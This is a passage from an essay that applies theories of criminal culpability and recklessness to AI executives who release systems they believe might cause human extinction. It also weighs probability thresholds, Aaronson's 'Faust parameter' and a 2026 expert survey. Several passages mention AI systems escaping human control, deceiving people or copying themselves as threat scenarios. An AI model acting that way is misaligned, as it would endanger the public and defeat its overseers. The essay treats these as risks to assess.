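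If two executives approve the same training run with the same beliefs about its dangers and benefits, then on Sarch's account they show the same disregard for the public, even if one loses sleep over it and the other doesn't. If instead one thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%, the second shows more disregard, because Sarch measures the reasons against an act by what the agent believes the facts to be.

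But if the reasons for the training run outweigh the reasons against it, neither executive has shown any disregard. Insufficient concern means less concern than is due, so judging whether a developer has shown it requires first deciding how much weight the dangers and benefits deserve. Quality-of-will theories explain why taking an unjustifiable risk reflects badly on a person, but they don't identify which risks are unjustifiable.

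### Is this still a theory of blame?

Alec Walen objects that Sarch has described how wrong an act is, not how culpable the agent is. Walen argues that culpability should concern the defects in a person's actual will, but Sarch largely ignores how bad the car thief's will was and considers only how bad it had to be for the thief to act that way. In Walen's view, criminal blame depends mainly on the wrong done, and blame that depends on the quality of someone's will is not criminal blame.

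Sarch replies that the agent's actual will still matters to his account in two ways. First, an act manifests disregard only if it was caused in part by the failure of a motive that ought to have held her back. Second, the method never gives a figure higher than her real error, so the figure always describes a real error of hers, though sometimes not all of it. He adds that his account would make a poor theory of wrongs, because culpability depends only on reasons the agent could have acted on, while whether lawmakers should treat an act as wrong can depend on matters she couldn't have taken into account, such as how much harm it happens to cause or whether banning it deters others.

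An excused act is wrong but not culpable, and Sarch's original formula did not distinguish the two. He imagines Alina, a scientist who steals enriched uranium because a gang will otherwise kidnap and torture her daughter. If the reasons for the theft deserve a weight of 20 and the reasons against it 50, the formula gives her a culpability of 30.1, though many people would say that she deserves none. So where there may be an excuse, Sarch now compares the agent with a person of reasonable firmness under the same pressure instead of a perfectly law-abiding citizen. Such a person might give saving her daughter a weight of 55 and would steal the uranium too. Alina's theft is therefore still wrong, but it does not show insufficient regard. A developer who offers competitive pressure as an excuse would have to show that a reasonably firm person would also endanger everyone rather than fall behind,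 which is much harder to believe.

Sarch's reply seems to succeed as a defence of a theory of criminal law. He thinks the state should assume that its citizens had the least bad motives compatible with what they did. The rest of us have no such obligation. Sarch himself distinguishes criminal culpability from moral blameworthiness. One of his characters, Ted, wants to bomb a mosque, takes a $10,000 bribe not to, and goes home to paint his fence. Ted has committed no crime, but Sarch calls him highly blameworthy morally. *The Problem of Pure Negligence* is more permissive about what counts as manifesting ill will, and accepts almost any causal link between the ill will and an act.

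For the moral charge against developers, then, Sarch's figure is best treated as a minimum. A minimum is still useful when outsiders know little about the private feelings of the people who run large companies. If a decision was unjustifiable given what an executive believed, and he has no excuse, it showed at least some disregard for the people it endangered. Evidence about his private feelings, such as letters to his mother, might reveal more disregard than this minimum, but not less.

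### Caring about humanity and caring about people

Suppose a founder gives half her salary to malaria charities. She started her company because she believes AI will cure most diseases, but she also believes there is a 10% chance that her next system will kill everyone. Nobody who knows her doubts that she loves humanity. Can she still have too little concern for individual people?

The founder's critics can draw on Strawson's point that each of us demands regard on our own behalf. Someone can be devoted to a group I belong to without giving me that regard. A farmer can be devoted to his herd and sit up all night with a sick cow, yet still send any one of the animals to slaughter when the herd would be better for it. He cares about the herd, and to him one healthy cow is as good as another. The founder may likewise want humanity to survive and flourish while regarding each person as replaceable.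 On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, good will requires conceiving of its ends in the right way. This leaves room for the criticism, since wanting humanity to do well is a different desire from wanting each person to live.

The critics can also borrow Strawson's description of the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as "an object of social policy", someone to manage, cure or train. Strawson allowed that this attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes treating the person as someone to reason or quarrel with. The founder has made a decision about eight billion lives, including those of people who would argue with her if they had the chance. Even if she means to benefit them, she might be taking the objective attitude towards them by not listening to them.

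Her defenders will reply that humanity is just the people who belong to it. When she hopes to cure cancer, she hopes to cure it for the people who have it. She can give every life its full weight and still put lives at risk, because the lives she hopes to save count fully too. A health official who approves a vaccine may know that it will kill one child in a million and save thousands. He can't name that child and has to think in terms of policy, but it would be absurd to accuse him of caring little about children. Refusing the vaccine would show less concern for the many who would otherwise catch the disease. Nobody can have personal feelings for eight billion strangers, so the most each of them can demand is that the founder give their interests due weight. A devoted friend of someone dying of cancer might even choose the same gamble for them.

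Concern for humanity and concern for each person can go together, as the defenders say, but they sometimes recommend different things. Suppose the founder's calculations favour going ahead only because of the trillions of people who might live in the distant future, and everyone alive today would be better off if she waited. She could go ahead out of a sincere love of humanity, but the people she was endangering could fairly complain that their lives had hardly affected her decision. She would answer that she counted each of them equally. Equal weight may still not be enough regard for someone whose life she is about to risk. A person can reasonably expect more from a stranger than to be counted as a tiny part of a total, so the founder's love of humanity does not by itself clear her of showing these people too little concern.

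Antill's test also helps here. Suppose a narrower system that could do medical research but could not escape human control would find most of the same cures ten years later. If the founder never looks into this option, it is hard to believe she gives much weight to the people she might kill, whatever she feels about mankind. If she looks into it and rejects it because hundreds of millions of patients would die during the delay, she may still be wrong to go ahead, but she has at least thought about them as people who could live or die.

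## Is all culpability a form of recklessness?

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think that too little concern for others explains all criminal guilt. On their view, a murderer and a driver who speeds past a crossing to catch a ferry have done the same kind of thing by putting other people at risk for reasons that weren't good enough. Alexander proposed a single account of culpability in *Insufficient concern* (2000). He and Ferzan, with contributions from Stephen Morse, then used it to redesign the whole of criminal law in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). *Redoing Criminal Law* (2021), by Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni, calls their proposals "at once commonsensical and mindbogglingly radical".

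The theory is attractive for judging AI developers because outsiders can rarely see how much an executive cares about the public. Alexander and Ferzan ask instead what risks he thought he was taking and why he took them, and the heads of AI companies have talked about both at length.

### The rule

Alexander and Ferzan's rule compares the risks that a person thinks she is imposing on others with her reasons for imposing them. It multiplies how bad each harm she thinks might result would be by how likely she thinks it is, then adds up the results. It does the same for what she hopes to achieve, and she is culpable if the risks outweigh the reasons. Simons explains in his review of the book that the rule uses the agent's own estimates of probability but not her own view of how much each outcome matters. Believing that a ferry matters more than a life would not change the calculation.

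To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a death has a weight of 1,000 and the driver hurrying for her ferry thinks there is a 5% chance that she will kill someone on the crossing. The risk then has a weight of 50. Catching the ferry has a weight of 4, and taking the bend at sixty raises her chance of catching it by 50 percentage points, so her reason for doing so has a weight of 2. The risk outweighs her reason by 48, so she is culpable.

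The same risk may be acceptable if she has a passenger who is bleeding to death. Suppose speeding raises his chance of survival by 40 percentage points. Her reason for speeding now has a weight of 400, far more than 50, so she is not culpable even if she kills a pedestrian.

Now suppose that she is alone and speeding because she hates the man who uses the crossing at six and wants to kill him. She still thinks she has a 5% chance of hitting him, so the risk is still 50. But Alexander and Ferzan would have juries sort reasons by quality, from evil through trivial to weighty enough to justify the act. On their view, an evil reason adds to her culpability instead of offsetting the risk. If the wish to kill has a weight of minus 300, her total is 350.

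### From recklessness to murder

Alexander and Ferzan use this rule to replace the mental states of the Model Penal Code. If the ferry driver instead thinks the chance of killing someone is 20%, her score rises from 48 to 198. At 50% it is 498, and at 99%, when she is practically certain that she will hit him, it is 988. Her reason and her way of choosing are the same throughout. Causing a death knowingly is therefore an extreme case of recklessness, in which the agent believes the risk is close to certainty.

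We can move from recklessness to purpose by keeping her estimate at 5% and making her reason worse. If she is speeding for a thrill that has no weight, her score is 50. If she wants to frighten the man, a reason with a weight of minus 50, her score is 100. If she wants to kill him, it is 350. Purpose is the extreme case on this second scale because the wish to kill is ordinarily among the worst reasons.

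On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, negligence is not culpable. The driver who is too absorbed in the timetable to think of the crossing does not believe that she is imposing any risk there, so she has no risk to weigh. The theory also replaces separate offences such as murder and arson. Alexander and Ferzan write that "we have only one crime", which a person can commit to a greater or lesser degree. They also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. Simons imagines a sadist called Franklin who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes that somebody will collide with him and get hurt. The risk is tiny, but Franklin has no good reason for imposing it, so his stroll is a crime on Alexander and Ferzan's theory.

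Alexander and Ferzan kept this basic picture in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018). They explain in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022) that they did not set out to rethink the theory, though they did rethink "a question or two". Most of the 2018 book deals with harder cases, such as failures to act and risks that depend on what other people do. Its opening chapter also restates that the duration of an act affects how culpable it is, a point that bears on AI.

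### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a chief executive thinks his company's next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and he releases it anyway. Nothing goes wrong, and within five years the system has helped to cure several cancers. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, this outcome does not affect his culpability, which depends on whether his reasons on the day of the release were good enough to justify a risk equivalent to 800 million deaths (10% of the eight billion people alive).

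In an interview for the University of Virginia's *Professor's New Book Tackles 'Problems and Puzzles' in Criminal Law*, Ferzan asked, "Why would you let luck determine what someone's punishment is?" One of the book's examples, which Simons finds persuasive, is a gang that makes twenty recruits fire at a victim. The recruits know that only one gun holds a live round, but not whose. It seems absurd to treat the recruit who happened to have it as worse than the other nineteen. And if bad luck in the results makes a reckless person more blameworthy, good luck ought to make him less so, but few people would want a lighter sentence for a drunk driver who happened to knock down an escaping murderer.

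*Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* (Walen, 2010) replies that we have to live with our luck everywhere else. If two people invest with equal care and only one makes a profit, the other can't demand a share. Walen thinks that someone who chooses wrongly likewise risks having to answer for the harm. Punishing him more severely when he causes harm shows the victim that she counts, and it deters people without the state having to police every culpable choice. These are good reasons for courts to consider results, but they don't show that a lucky gambler had any more concern for the people he endangered than an unlucky one. They also don't apply to human extinction, because there would be no victim left to vindicate and nobody left to deter.

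A good outcome may still affect what a developer can do next. If ten systems have behaved well, the executive might sensibly lower his estimate of the risk for the eleventh. Under the theory, his culpability for the eleventh decision would then depend on the lower estimate, but that estimate would not excuse his first ten decisions.

The true level of danger doesn't matter either, just as it didn't for the driver who didn't know that the road was closed. An executive who believes in a 10% danger is just as culpable if AI could never have killed anyone. People who regard extinction by AI as science fiction may find this silly, and compare the developers to a man who sticks pins into a doll to kill his neighbour, a case criminal lawyers have long argued about. Prosecuting him might waste a court's time. But if the neighbour found out, she would have good reason to think badly of him, even if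 she was sure that the pins were harmless, because as far as he knew he was killing her.

On this theory, the benefits also depend on what the executive believes. If he sincerely thinks there is a 50% chance that his system will save a billion lives, Alexander and Ferzan would credit him with 500 million expected lives saved, even if everyone outside the company finds this absurd. An enthusiast who overestimates what AI can do may therefore have both enormous expected harms and enormous expected benefits to weigh.

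### When does a developer let go?

Alexander and Ferzan think that culpability begins only when a person gives up complete control of a risk. In their view, a man who points a gun at a woman and fully intends to shoot has not attempted murder until he pulls the trigger, because until then he can still change his mind, although he may be guilty of frightening her. Lawyers call this a last-act test. In *The Locus of Culpability*, a chapter of the 2009 book, they take this view as settled and ask what counts as a single culpable act.

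Walen objects to Alexander and Ferzan's theory with the case of a man who chases a woman through a crowd, waving a gun and trying to get a clean shot, until he loses her among the other people. Because he never fired, the theory seems to make him no more culpable than a practical joker who runs through the crowd with a realistic toy gun. Walen thinks the theory therefore wrongly equates some attempted murders with pranks.

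The test is less lenient than this example suggests. Simons points out that a man carrying a loaded gun often realises that he might drop it, or that it might go off in a struggle. If so, he has already unleashed a risk he doesn't fully control, though a much smaller one than firing would. He escapes blame for that risk only if he is confident that the gun can't go off until he pulls the trigger.

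For an AI developer, the last act could be training a system, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. Training is like loading the gun if everyone involved is confident that the system can do no harm until somebody releases it, but that confidence is hard to sustain after the attack on Hugging Face. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, a developer who thinks there is even a small chance that a system will escape during testing has unleashed that risk by the time the test begins. Using the system internally adds risk if the developer gives it access to the company's computers or has it write the code for its successor. Release adds the risk of whatever millions of users might do with it. After release, the company can still withdraw the system if it runs only on the company's own servers, but not if people have downloaded it.

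There may therefore be no single moment at which blame begins. A developer can unleash a small risk in training and larger ones later, and has to justify each of them. It may also have to justify leaving a system running after learning that it is dangerous, although failures to act are hard to fit into a theory built around unleashing risks. Douglas Husak argues in *Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan on Omissions and Normative Ignorance* that Alexander and Ferzan's views on omissions should have made them doubt some of their most basic claims.

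Developers sometimes say they will stop if their tests reveal a serious danger. The last-act test helps them, because Alexander and Ferzan don't think a person imposes a risk merely by leaving herself free to do wrong later. Critics answer that people do treat their own future choices as risks. A man trying to give up drinking, for example, doesn't keep whisky in the house, because he knows he may later decide to drink it. Coxon's worry that racing would lead companies to cut corners is also about future choices. A company that shares this worry can't be sure it will stop if its tests reveal a serious danger.

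The person who trains a system is often not the person who decides to release it. An engineer who hands over a finished model no longer controls what the chief executive does with it, so for her the last act may come months before the release. Alexander and Ferzan's later book has a chapter on "risking other people's riskings", in which they argue that some harms that other people go on to cause don't count against the person who made them possible. They regard merchants as a hard case. A company that sells access to a powerful model, knowing that a few customers will misuse it, looks rather like a merchant. The comparison doesn't help the company if the danger is that the system will escape and kill people without any customer's assistance.

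### Is the formula as simple as it looks?

Simons doubts that Alexander and Ferzan have simplified very much. A man who shoots at someone he wants dead is more culpable than a man who fires into the air believing there is a small risk of killing somebody. Alexander and Ferzan don't want each jury to decide from scratch how much more culpable he is, so they suggest that legislators fix weights for different interests and reasons, and that judges use a sentencing matrix. Simons expects the old crimes to reappear under this system, with the first man guilty of something very like attempted murder and the second of reckless use of a firearm.

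He also thinks the sums leave out moral distinctions. In an example he takes from Katz, a driver is speeding to hospital. It would be worse for her to knowingly kill one pedestrian to save five passengers than to take a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger. But the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both cases. With a weight of 1,000 for each life, the first act even scores better on the formula, because her reasons exceed the risk by 4,000 rather than 800. Simons concludes that knowingly causing a death differs in kind from risking one. If he is right, a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may need much more than nine times the benefits that would justify a 10% chance.

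Alexander and Ferzan can reply that a simple principle may be complicated to apply. They already accept that the distribution of a risk can matter. They say that if the benefits of building a tunnel justify the likely deaths of several unknown people, it doesn't follow that the builders may go ahead knowing that the noise will kill Sam, who lives next to the site, has a rare medical condition and can't be moved. This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Simons, since the builders can no longer add up expected deaths to determine whether they may dig. The formula is more useful for deciding what to ask an executive than for judging the answers.

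### Kim and Larry

Simons thinks intending harm, too, differs in kind from believing that one risks causing it. In his example, Kim and Larry both want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range, with a 99% chance of killing him. Kim wants more of a challenge, so she fires her only bullet from across the room, with a 30% chance. Simons asks whether Kim is really much less culpable than Larry just because she made the shot harder.

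With the weights used for the drivers, Kim is less culpable than Larry. She scores 600, with 300 for the risk and 300 for her wish to kill, while Larry scores 1,290. Alexander and Ferzan could narrow the gap by giving the wish to kill a far greater weight. If it were 10,000, Kim would score 10,300 and Larry 10,990, a difference of about 6%. They could also count Kim's desire for excitement as a further bad reason, since she has turned a killing into a sport.

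This reply works only if a bad reason counts in full however small the chance of success. Alexander and Ferzan discount good reasons by the probability of achieving them. If they discounted the wish to kill in the same way, Kim's total would always be less than a third of Larry's, because both parts of it would depend on her 30%. If they instead count the wish in full, and give it enough weight to bring Kim's total close to Larry's, the intention accounts for almost all of both totals and the believed risk hardly matters, which is close to what Simons was saying.

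If Antill is right about reluctant killers, intention may not always be worse than recklessness. A theory that treats intention as one kind of bad reason among others can allow for this more easily than one that always ranks intention as worst. So it isn't enough for AI developers to point out that they don't want anybody to die.

On the other hand, the formula can produce startling results for people who don't want anybody to die. If the chief executive's reasons make up for 99% of the danger he believes in, the shortfall is 1% of 800 million deaths, or eight million. If culpability depends on the size of the gap between risks and reasons, he is about six million times as culpable as Larry. But Alexander and Ferzan also say that people whose reasons almost justify the risks they take are only minimally culpable. That suggests measuring the gap as a proportion of the risk, which would make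 the executive barely culpable. The choice between these measures makes little difference for most drivers and gunmen, but it determines whether someone who thinks he is risking the whole human race is nearly innocent or the worst criminal in history.

### Is insufficient concern a feeling?

Simons' remaining objection is that Alexander and Ferzan use "insufficient concern" in two ways. Often the phrase just expresses a judgment that the risks someone took outweighed her reasons for taking them, whatever her feelings. But it can also describe an attitude, such as callousness, which a jury might look for as a separate fact about her.

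Alexander and Ferzan's example of Darla and Abe shows the difference. Darla is very fond of Abe, but she plays Russian roulette with him, pulls the trigger and kills him. She may well be devastated. If blame depended on her feelings for Abe, she might not be to blame at all. Alexander and Ferzan say that her choice still manifests culpable indifference to human life, by which they mean that a game was not a good enough reason to risk killing him. Simons agrees that her fondness and remorse are no defence.

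He thinks they slip into the other meaning when they discuss deliberation. They claim that if two people take the same risk for the same reasons, the one who had more time to reflect shows insufficient concern to a greater extent. A verdict about risks and reasons would be the same for both people, so the claim seems to be about an attitude after all.

Sarch's account of culpability, which looks at how much weight a person's choice gives to others' interests, suggests a way to bring the two meanings together. Darla may love Abe and still, when she pulls the trigger, treat his life as worth less than a moment's excitement. To judge her reasons inadequate is then also to judge the attitude on which she acted. Time to reflect might matter because a rushed choice is weaker evidence of how someone weighs things when thinking clearly.

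Leaders of AI companies often defend their companies by pointing out how long and how seriously they have thought about the danger. If reflection aggravates culpability, this defence could backfire. Thinking may have led them to take precautions that lower the risk, or to find better reasons for going ahead. But if the risk is still unjustifiable, then on Alexander and Ferzan's view they are more culpable than people who took it with little thought.

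### Should the negligent go free?

Alexander and Ferzan's most unpopular conclusion is that nobody is culpable for a risk she didn't notice. In their example, Sam and Ruth are hosting a dinner party for people who could help their careers. They leave their small child in the bath with the water running and go down to greet the first guests, correctly believing they have plenty of time to get back. They then become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child, who drowns.

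Most people would blame them severely. Alexander and Ferzan answer that once Sam and Ruth had forgotten the bath, they had no power to remember it, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they can't control. Margareth Etienne, reviewing the book, thinks the argument is right but that most of us could not accept the result.

They do allow blame for an earlier choice that leads someone to overlook a danger. Suppose a man notices on his way home that his brakes are soft. He knows he will probably forget by morning, so he plans to write himself a note. If he then decides not to bother, he may be reckless at that moment, whatever happens the next day. If he instead forgets the note because he arrives to news that his daughter has been badly hurt, he is not reckless. Simons objects that on their theory he would also escape blame if he forgot because of a phone call about a bank robbery he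 was planning. Similarly, if everyone at an AI company forgets a worrying test result because a rival has just launched a better product, it seems wrong to treat them like the father.

Simons also changes the story of Sam and Ruth so that they remember the child but assure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream. In his version, they believe this because they care more about their guests than about checking. They have noticed all the relevant facts and drawn a grossly unreasonable conclusion that suits them. Alexander and Ferzan would have to acquit Sam and Ruth, who sincerely think there is no danger. An executive who tells himself that his engineers would certainly notice a dangerous system in time may be making the same mistake for similar reasons.

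Walen thinks the argument from control would also excuse callous people, whom Alexander and Ferzan blame. If Ruth can't help forgetting the bath, a callous person can't help thinking that she cares enough about others. Alexander and Ferzan admit that they can only assert, not fully defend, their view that people are culpable for misjudging how good their reasons are but not for getting the facts wrong. Walen would rather blame people for both kinds of mistake, and he judges negligence by what Ruth would have noticed if she had been reasonably attentive to other people's needs all along.

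Mitchell Berman offers a compromise in *Negligence and Culpability* (2022). He distinguishes being blameworthy for an act from deserving to suffer for it, and argues that a negligent person can be blameworthy even if Alexander and Ferzan are right that she isn't culpable in their sense. He thinks the state may punish her too, but that her lack of culpability significantly limits how severely. This seems a fair way to treat an executive who missed the danger because he did not much care who might get hurt. The people he endangered can blame him for that even though he did not knowingly risk their lives.

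## How likely must a catastrophe be before risking it is reckless?

An executive who saw the danger may still say that it was too small to worry about. Everybody takes some risks with other people's lives, if only by driving to work, and ordinary driving isn't considered reckless. This suggests that there is some probability below which taking a risk isn't reckless. When the danger is human extinction, thoughtful people propose thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands.

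### Why the law ignores small risks

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they disregard a "substantial" risk. This requirement helps prevent prosecutions for everyday risks. A woman who puts a flowerpot on her windowsill knows that it could conceivably fall on someone. Without the requirement, a prosecutor could charge her if he thought her reasons for wanting flowers didn't justify that risk. Juries would also have to decide whether going to a concert justifies a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a cyclist on the way.

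Alexander and Ferzan drop the requirement that a risk be substantial, because even a tiny risk needs a good reason. Simons agrees that the requirement should go, or at least that it should not protect people who act for an especially bad reason. In one of Alexander and Ferzan's examples, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she means to murder. She is no more likely to hit a pedestrian than any other careful driver, but they conclude that her driving is reckless because only she benefits from the journey and that benefit has no social value.

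Alexander and Ferzan's harder case is Deborah, who drives just as carefully and means no harm, but barely enjoys driving. Even careful driving endangers people, and she gains almost nothing that could justify the danger. They think it is a close question whether she should drive at all.

This seems harsh on Deborah. Simons replies that when risks are this low, the people exposed to them often consent, or would if they knew all the facts. If other drivers and pedestrians don't mind Deborah driving for very slight reasons, she may do so. He thinks a small benefit to someone else can also justify the risk. If Frankie takes the car to drop a friend at the shops, her driving is probably justifiable, whatever she plans to do when she arrives.

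The arithmetic also supports a more lenient judgment of Deborah than Alexander and Ferzan's. Suppose her chance of killing someone on a short drive is one in ten million. If a death has a weight of 1,000, as it did for the ferry driver, the risk has a weight of 0.0001. Catching the ferry had a weight of 4, so Deborah's drive outweighs the risk if it is worth more than one forty-thousandth as much as catching the ferry. Most people's journeys easily meet that standard. Dropping the threshold would therefore not make ordinary drivers criminals, because even a minor reason can justify a risk this small.

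A one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone, by contrast, amounts to 800 deaths on average, with a weight of 800,000, and no amount of mild enjoyment will outweigh that. The Code's drafters told juries to consider the nature of a risk as well as its degree, so a court could perhaps call even this risk substantial. But if "substantial" just means "likely", it excludes some of the worst risks a person could take.

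### Eight thousand deaths on average

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström tries to find the point at which taking a risk with AI becomes reckless. He imagines Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out. If the chance that it would end civilisation were one in 10³⁰, Häggström would not be concerned. He points out that crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world than that. Small events can have large effects, as when a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

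A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is harder to judge. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Few people would let a car company make a new model that it expected to kill 8,000 bystanders.

But 8,000 expected deaths differ from 8,000 actual deaths. The health official whose vaccine kills one child in a million can be fairly sure that if ten million children receive it, about ten will die. With GPT-5, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that everyone died, and otherwise nobody would. Some people find this less troubling, since almost certainly no one will die. Others find it much worse, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. Häggström mentions a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this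 planet. If they count too, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to ten billion expected deaths.

Häggström does not base his argument on future generations. He thinks it unnecessary to argue about people a million years away when AI may kill those alive now. He is also unwilling to say that a one-in-a-million risk is wrong purely because of the 8,000 expected deaths, partly because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can lead to very strange conclusions. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population assume that people settle other galaxies. With populations that large, even a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe can mean trillions of expected deaths, which would make it irresponsible even to cross the street.

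The calculation also depends on guesses that nobody can check. No one can tell whether a probability is one in 10²⁰ or one in 10²³, but choosing one over the other changes the answer a thousandfold. The chance that crossing the street starts a war may also be matched by an equal chance that it prevents one.

### A paradox about tiny probabilities

A sensible rule for ignoring very small chances would be useful, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. They imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and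 less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any of them.

If every swap is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves her better off, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this result "reckless", because it implies that she should give up a sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something vastly better. A theory can avoid this by allowing that she may refuse one of the swaps, but it then implies that she may pass up a gain of any size to avoid a slightly greater risk, which they call "timid". The remaining possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which most people find hard to make sense of.

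"Reckless" is a technical term here for a theory of value, not a person, and the dying woman endangers only herself. Someone who applied such a theory to losses might be absurdly cautious about other people's lives, giving up almost any benefit to avoid one chance in 10²¹ of destroying a sufficiently vast future. But the founder of an AI company who applied the same theory to gains could conclude that they should stake everyone's life on a tiny chance of paradise across the galaxy. Most of the people whose lives were staked would call that reckless in the ordinary sense.

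The paradox is a good reason not to condemn someone for taking a chance of one in 10²¹. It applies much less to chances of one in a hundred, which people routinely weigh when deciding whether to have an operation or fit a smoke alarm.

### The Trinity test

As the Manhattan Project's scientists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, some of them wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, the physicists generally thought it would not, but three of them investigated further because so much was at stake. In their report, whose first author was Emil Konopinski, they found that ignition was very unlikely. But they also wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, which made further work "highly desirable".

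The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström treats it as an example of people pressing on despite an open question, but the report is dated 1946, so those in charge can't have read exactly this document beforehand. Still, the report shows that a year after the bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere, the people who had studied the question most closely wanted someone to check their reasoning.

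Their doubt was about the argument, and that kind of doubt limits how small a risk anyone can honestly claim. To use invented numbers, suppose a physicist calculated that the risk was zero, but thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that his calculations contained a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance that the atmosphere would ignite if they did. He would then put the overall risk at one in 100,000. With more than two billion people alive in 1945, that is over 20,000 expected deaths. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but he would not have known that then.

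Häggström sees a resemblance between the Konopinski report and what OpenAI published about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that it needed more research to characterise the risks fully, and released the model. The resemblance is real, but the physicists had the easier task because they could calculate whether a known reaction would release enough energy to sustain itself, and no comparable calculation exists for an AI system that might outwit its developers.

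AI developers' own estimates are far above one in a million. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over 100,000 times as large. A developer who appeals to puzzles about tiny probabilities is not addressing a risk of that size.

### Two per cent

Some people think a risk much greater than one in a million would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that plenty of other things could wipe us out even without advanced AI, and that the hope that AI will save us from them is worth a 2% risk.

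With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of killing everyone is equivalent to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström thinks some people will find the figure shocking. He doesn't give a precise threshold of his own, but says the acceptable risk is far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He admits that others may dispute this, but argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

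The name "Faust parameter" is a little unfortunate, because Faust staked only his own soul, while someone who acts on a Faust parameter of 2% puts everyone at risk. My high tolerance for danger may be a good reason to let me climb mountains, but it is not much of a reason to let me take my neighbours up with me. A percentage alone cannot settle whether their agreement matters, or whether the benefits could justify going ahead without it.

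Häggström also warns against applying the figure to one release at a time. He compares Altman to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a canal bridge as it opens, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Hardly anyone would agree even once. If the driver did it every day, he would more likely than not be dead within ten weeks.

The risks of AI releases add up in the same way. If each release has a 2% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 82% after ten releases and 67% after twenty, and it falls below half after 35. Five companies would reach that point by releasing seven models each, and each company could still say that none of its releases carried more than a 2% risk. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

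This objection applies less to Aaronson, who was talking about the whole of continued AI development, than to a careless use of his number. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 2% however the earlier releases turn out. The risks may have a common cause, such as a flaw in the way every company trains its models, and a long run of harmless releases would then be some evidence that the flaw isn't there. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the thirty-fifth might be far more dangerous than the first. The earlier releases would be reassuring only if those models had been able to do the harm in question.

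### What 272 experts thought

Estimates from a few well-known people may not be representative, so it helps to survey a larger group. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI and its risks from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

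The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds, and the experts rated those they knew about. For each kind, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

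On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. The figure for cyberattacks and weapons was 21%. With the pragmatic efforts, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

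These numbers don't settle the matter, because "catastrophe" here means something much milder than extinction. A million deaths would count, and so would $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, which is why false information has a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks into a chance of at least one catastrophe, since they didn't ask about that and the risks are probably connected.

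The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Some volunteered for the survey, which may have attracted people who were already worried. They were also specialists in AI risk without a track record of accurate prediction, and such specialists often assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths have produced probability estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030.

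Even the lower estimates give little support to the view that the danger is negligible. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths, and a 0.35% chance is 2.8 million. The lowest estimate is still a hundred times Häggström's one in a million. The forecasters and the specialists disagree about whether the danger is large or enormous, but neither group puts its probability near the level at which expected value reasoning becomes unreliable.

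The difference between the two scenarios may matter more to a charge of recklessness than the estimates in either one. The experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the risk posed by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and the risk posed by misaligned AI from 17% to 9%. If they are roughly right, people could remove much of the danger with reasonable effort. A risk that someone could easily avoid is very hard to justify, however small it is. But the scenario did not specify the efforts, and some would fall to governments, so a developer is answerable only for those within its power.

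### One model or the whole programme?

A company builds and releases one model at a time, so a developer might reasonably say that its latest model will not kill anyone, whatever may happen in 2030.

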